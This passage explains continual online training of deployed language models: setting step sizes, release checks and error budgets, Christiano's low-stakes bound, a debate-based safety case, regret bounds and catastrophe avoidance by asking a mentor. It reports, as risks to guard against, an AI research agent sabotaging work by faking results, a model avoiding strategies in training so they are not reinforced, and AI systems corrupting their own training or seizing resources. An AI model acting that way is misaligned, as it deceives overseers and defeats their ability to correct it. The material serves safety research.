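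Rollback, which restores an earlier checkpoint, limits how long a failure lasts, as it did with GPT-4o. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) automates it for ordinary training by restoring the last good weights and halving the step size when the loss rises abruptly. Rollback also discards any useful updates made after the checkpoint. It works well when behaviour worsens suddenly but poorly when it worsens gradually, because the previous checkpoint is then almost as bad.

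### Choosing the settings

Nobody can measure the best weights of a large network, so a developer has to apply the scalar model to a measurable behaviour, such as reply length. The procedure below is therefore an extrapolation, and its numbers come from the reply-length example unless otherwise noted.

1. **Measure the systematic error b first.** Ask experts to judge the best length for a sample of requests and compare their answers with users' feedback. If the differences typically vary by 40 words, 100 requests give b to within about 4 words. If b is larger than the combined error from noise and lag, here about 5 words, correct the feedback before adjusting anything else.

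2. **Estimate the noise variance r.** Split each batch at random into two halves and average each half. The difference between the two averages has variance 4r. Then calculate r from S₀ and S₁ as well. If the second figure is much larger, the users in each batch share errors, and larger batches will help less than expected.

3. **Estimate the movement, δ and q.** Divide the total change in the behaviour by the number of updates to get δ. With a true value of 0.1, three months of updates would give 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.05. Estimate q by maximum likelihood, after removing daily and weekly patterns that could pass for movement.

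4. **Choose the step size η** that minimises ηr/(2 − η) + q/[η(2 − η)] + (δ/η)². In the example it is about 0.06. If the estimates of movement are poor, choose a somewhat larger step.

5. **Choose the anchor strength λ** from the largest typical fluctuation s that is acceptable where feedback exerts no pull: λ = ηc/(2s²). In the anchor example, with η = 0.01 and c = 1, keeping s to 0.1 requires λ = 0.5. That would also hold a behaviour with a feedback pull of 1 a third of the way back to the reference. If this is too much, use a weaker anchor and replay examples of the behaviour that must not change, or freeze the weights and use a memory.

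6. **Set the release check and the release interval together.** Divide 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate to get the number of clean tests. Then multiply the chance of passing a bad checkpoint by the number of releases per year. If the result is too high, release less often, and compare the extra lag, δ for each update of delay, with the error that is already there.

7. **Repeat the estimates** when S₁ moves clearly away from zero or a change detector raises an alarm. Measure b again on a fixed schedule, because neither signal responds to a constant systematic error.

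## How much residual misbehaviour a deployment can tolerate

Before setting a release check, a developer has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day and 1 in 100,000 is bad. That makes 1,000 bad replies a day, or 365,000 a year. This rate may be acceptable or disastrous, depending on how much harm each failure does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether many failures happen together.

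### From error rates to harm

If a deployment gives 1,000 bad replies a day and each wastes two minutes of a different person's time, the lost time adds up to 33 hours a day. But suppose that one bad reply in a million contributes to a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. At the same error rate, the deployment would give 365,000 bad replies a year, and the chance of at least one such incident in that year would be 31%.

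Reversibility matters because it gives the developer time to respond. If a bad checkpoint causes repairable harm, restoring the previous checkpoint twice as fast roughly halves the total harm. But if the model has deleted someone's only copy of a database, a fast response does not help them.

Errors that occur together can do more harm than the same number spread out. If the 1,000 daily failures are independent, the daily count will usually stay between about 940 and 1,060. If instead one bad checkpoint causes the whole year's 365,000 failures during its five hours of use, it fails on 1.75% of its replies. Such a burst is easier to notice, but it can overwhelm the support staff and code reviewers who would normally catch the failures.

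A developer can therefore set a separate limit for each kind of failure. The limits below are illustrative, and the last column uses the earlier rule that showing that a failure rate is below p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests with no failures.

| Kind of failure | Tolerated number | Rate per reply | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has to ask again | 1 million a day | 1 in 100 | 300 |
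| Faulty code that a team can roll back | 1,000 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Permanent loss of a user's data | 1 a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Damage of over $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 365 trillion | 1,100 trillion |

A checkpoint in use for five hours sends about 21 million replies in total, and testing it for data loss would take 14 times that many. The developer has to control the last two kinds of failure in other ways, such as denying the model permission to delete data.

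### The low-stakes setting

In some deployments, only the average error rate matters. Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. AI systems in such a situation must be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources. When circumstances change, the model may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

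The formal definition uses three quantities:

- T is the total number of decisions the model makes.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost. It limits the difference in expected value between any two outputs at one step, assuming that the model behaves ideally from then on.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the model makes before training on the data from a given decision can take effect.

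The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to at most order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. ρk is the damage the model can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

To derive the bound, Christiano starts with a run in which an aligned model makes every decision, then replaces its decisions one at a time with the real model's. Each replacement changes the outcome by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the total loss. Standard results on online learning limit such a sum to order √T if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the aligned model is fixed and the training objective is perfect.

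How useful the bound is depends on what counts as a decision. If every reply counts separately, then for the chatbot with a five-hour update cycle, k is about 21 million and T is 36.5 billion a year. With the bound's unstated constant set to 1, the permitted loss is about 4 trillion times ρ, roughly a hundred times the loss from a year in which every reply was as harmful as possible. The bound is much tighter if all the replies between two updates count as one decision. Then k is 1 and T is about 1,750, so the permitted loss equals 42 cycles of the worst possible replies, or 2.4% of the year's cycles.

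A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, the situation can get worse step by step if people cannot understand what the AI is doing. Retraining prevents this only if the feedback identifies the harmful steps. Assuming a perfect objective therefore excludes the systematic errors described earlier.

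### Online training in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the low-stakes idea to a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside a company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

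The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides who won, and training rewards them accordingly. The aim is to let people judge work that they could not check directly. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the models close to their best strategies.
2. Models that play these strategies make mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
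3. Online training during deployment keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

(Here ε is an error rate, not the feedback noise εₜ of the scalar model.)

The third claim relies on online training to deal with changing circumstances. The company uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the model every k steps with the same reward function as before. Buhl and colleagues write that the total loss could then be of order ρk√T in a low-stakes setting with a perfect objective.

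For the fourth claim, they argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions within one run, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to commit so many. How unlikely depends largely on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, ε is 1 in 1,000 and Z is 10. The chance of ten or more errors is about 1 in 10 million if they are independent, but almost 10% if they always come in blocks of ten, even though the average rate is the same.

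A limit on the average error rate can guarantee little more than this. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least Z errors is at most the expected number of errors divided by Z, which is 10% here. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as a maximally competent adversary could make them, so a developer could not assume that errors occur independently. Guaranteeing that the chance of at least Z errors is below 1 in 10,000, whatever the pattern of errors, would require an error rate of one in a million.

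Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind, partly because developers lack a way to show that the model is not avoiding successful strategies during training to prevent them from being reinforced.

### Do random errors wash out?

Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so they worry only about systematic errors. If the target is fixed, random errors do wash out when the step size shrinks at a suitable rate or checkpoints are averaged, but a constant step size without averaging leaves the noise floor.

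Before deployment, the company can remove most of the random error by shrinking the steps. During deployment, the third claim requires steps large enough to correct the model when circumstances change, and with steps that large, the judges' random mistakes also shift the model. Averaging checkpoints to reduce this effect would slow the correction. There is also a small chance that noise moves the model into a different stable habit, and the error rate could then exceed ε for as long as the habit lasts.

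### Static and dynamic regret

The √T bound also depends on what the model's performance is compared with. Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of a benchmark. If fₜ(x) is the loss from choosing x at step t and the learner chooses xₜ, then

static regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

Static regret compares the learner with the best single choice for the whole run, while dynamic regret compares it with a sequence u₁, u₂, … that can change at every step. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that guarantees on dynamic regret are strictly stronger.

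*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the loss is x² for the first half of a run of T steps and x² − 2x for the second. The best fixed choice is ½, but the best choice at each step is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. A learner that always chooses ½ has zero static regret, which is measured against the best fixed choice, but a dynamic regret of T/4, which is measured against the best choice at each step. Similarly, if the best reply length is 100 words for six months and 200 for the next six, a chatbot that always writes 150 words does as well as any chatbot with a fixed reply length could, but its replies are always 50 words too long or too short.

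If the loss in the scalar model is the squared distance from the target, the dynamic regret against the moving target is the total squared error. The table omits the starting error and uses r = 1, with moving targets that typically shift by 0.01 per update.

| Target and step size | Total after 1 year (1,750 updates) | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, step of 1/t | 8 | 10 |
| Fixed, constant step of 0.1 | 92 | 920 |
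| Wandering, best constant step | 18 | 176 |
| Moving steadily, best constant step | 99 | 990 |

The average error per update shrinks towards zero only in the first row. In the other rows, every update adds the same error on average, so the total error grows in proportion to T.

Besbes and colleagues show when this growth is unavoidable. Let B be the total change in the loss function over a run, counting the largest change at any point between each step and the next. One way to adapt is to divide the run into blocks of m steps and restart the learner in each block. Their bound on the dynamic regret is then about

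(T/m) × (static regret over m steps) + 2mB

Longer blocks give the learner more time to improve, while shorter ones keep it from relying on outdated information. If the static regret over a block is of order √m, the best block length is of order (T/B)^(2/3), which gives a total of order

B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

If B stays constant as the run gets longer, the average loss per step still falls to zero. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the run length T, and Besbes and colleagues proved that every learning method then has a total loss proportional to T on some sequence of loss functions.

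*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar result based on P, the total distance the benchmark moves. For convex losses, the best achievable guarantee is of order √(T(1 + P)). When the benchmark moves by δ at every step, P is about δT, and the guarantee grows roughly as √δ × T.

These are worst-case results, but in the scalar model a target that moves at random also causes a loss proportional to T. By the earlier theorem on Gaussian noise and movement, no method using the same readings can reduce the totals in the third row.

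A bound on total loss is also a poor guide to the checkpoint that users have now. Cutler and colleagues point out that regret bounds do not generally limit the error of the latest weights, so a model could perform well over the year as a whole and still perform badly today.

Christiano anticipated the objection about moving benchmarks and gave two replies. The first is that similar methods yield bounds against a changing model. This is true, but those bounds grow with the benchmark's movement, so the average loss vanishes only if the movement slows. The second is that matching the single most competent aligned model at the end of training would be enough. That benchmark is fixed, so the √T bound can apply.

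The second reply is stronger than the reply-length example suggests, because fixed weights can handle changes that show up in the prompt, as with recipes and tax questions. The target moves only when the right answer changes and the input doesn't show it. The target may therefore move much less for a model that can look up current information than for one that has to store every fact in its weights.

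Christiano also acknowledges that the bound is unproven for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. He expects similar behaviour in practice, partly because any difficulty in finding good weights should affect aligned and unaligned models alike.

### Is the floor below the limit?

Defenders of the safety case can reply that it never required the error rate to reach zero. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the total loss as of order

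ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term already grows in proportion to T. The third claim also allows the error rate to rise from ε′ to ε during deployment, which leaves some room for random fluctuation. The argument can therefore still hold under noise and drift, but it depends on whether the lasting error rate is below ε and whether the deployment can tolerate ε.

The scalar model shows how such a comparison would work. Fluctuation multiplies the rate of rare misbehaviour by about exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of its log-odds across checkpoints. If the model at its target misbehaves at rate ε′, the claim requires

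exp(s²/2) ≤ ε/ε′

In the earlier example, the log-odds change by 10 per unit of weight and the target typically wanders by 0.01 per update. If ε is twice ε′, any constant step between about 0.004 and 0.023 satisfies the condition. If ε is only 1.5 times ε′, no constant step satisfies it, because even the best one multiplies the average rate by 1.65. The developer would then need better feedback or a more cautious target, which might make the model refuse more harmless requests.

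This comparison is not yet possible in practice because s is unknown for deployed models. Systematic mistakes by the judges also count towards the error rate, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

### Errors that cannot be undone

A √T bound lets the total number of serious errors keep growing. Over a million decisions, it permits about 1,000 errors of the maximum severity, or an average of one in a thousand. That may be acceptable if people can repair each error, but a single irreparable error can outweigh all the good decisions.

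Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore measure success by a product. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout the run is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If each decision carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63% after 10,000 decisions and over 99.99% after 100,000, even though the average risk per decision is the same. For the total risk to stay well below 100% over an unlimited run, the risk per decision must fall fast enough that the sum of the risks stays finite. Any constant rate of irreparable errors above zero makes that sum infinite.

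Learning by trial and error is unsuitable here because the first serious error may be irreversible. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner can instead ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The learner never sees the probabilities μₜ. Plaut and colleagues assume that reusing the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two, so the learner can rely on earlier advice in similar situations.

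Even with this help, the problem cannot be solved in general. If the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help falls to zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even though the mentor would have avoided it. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. There are more sections than questions, so the learner has to guess in most of them.

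Small risks add up over many decisions. In a rough calculation with 10,000 sections, a million decisions and L = 1, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. But if the learner has asked about very few sections, it guesses wrong about 500,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The result is much better when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The method of Plaut and colleagues keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. It requests help at random times and whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The random requests keep the number of mistakes low, and the requests in unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be. As the run gets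 longer, the share of decisions that need help approaches zero, as does the added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

As the number of decisions T grows, the added risk and the frequency of questions fall at a rate that depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a billion decisions, the learner would ask questions about 3% of the time if n = 1 and 61% of the time if n = 10. A language model handles far more varied situations, so the theorem guarantees little reduction in how often it must ask, unless a few features are enough to identify the dangerous situations.

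The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed and that distance is a good guide to danger. If the safe action changes over time, old advice can become unsafe even in a familiar situation. If the mentor is careless, the learner will be nearly as careless, because the guarantee only compares the two.

A developer can apply the same principle without the full method by requiring human approval for irreversible actions. If 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's 100 million daily replies proposed such an action, people would have to review 10,000 a day. At five minutes each, that would take about 100 full-time reviewers. The reviews protect users only if the software recognises which actions are irreversible and the reviewers can judge them.

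Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, because retraining comes too late and a few errors may be enough to cause disaster. They suggest, among other ideas, applying a process like online training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They expect this to help, but not to solve the problem completely.

### Published limits

No developer or regulator appears to have published an error budget, such as a maximum number of harmful replies per million, for a continually updated language model. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR wrote in *Common Elements* that there was no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

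The closest substitutes for a limit on tolerable misbehaviour are company frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do or could do on their own. It also considers the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards and a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It decides by "a holistic judgment", and its criteria for accepting risk include no numerical failure rate. The tiers for loss of control are still largely exploratory.

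The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion specifies how severe an incident must be, but a budget must also limit how often such incidents may happen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

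Safety cases could eventually supply the missing numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses methods from such industries to propose a better foundation for AI safety cases. Its case study covers deceptive alignment and weapons-related capabilities.

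A safety case for a model that changes every few hours would have to cover the update process as well as the current checkpoint. It would need a limit for each kind of failure, evidence that the combined effect of noise, lag and systematic error stays below it, and a separate argument for failures that cannot be undone.
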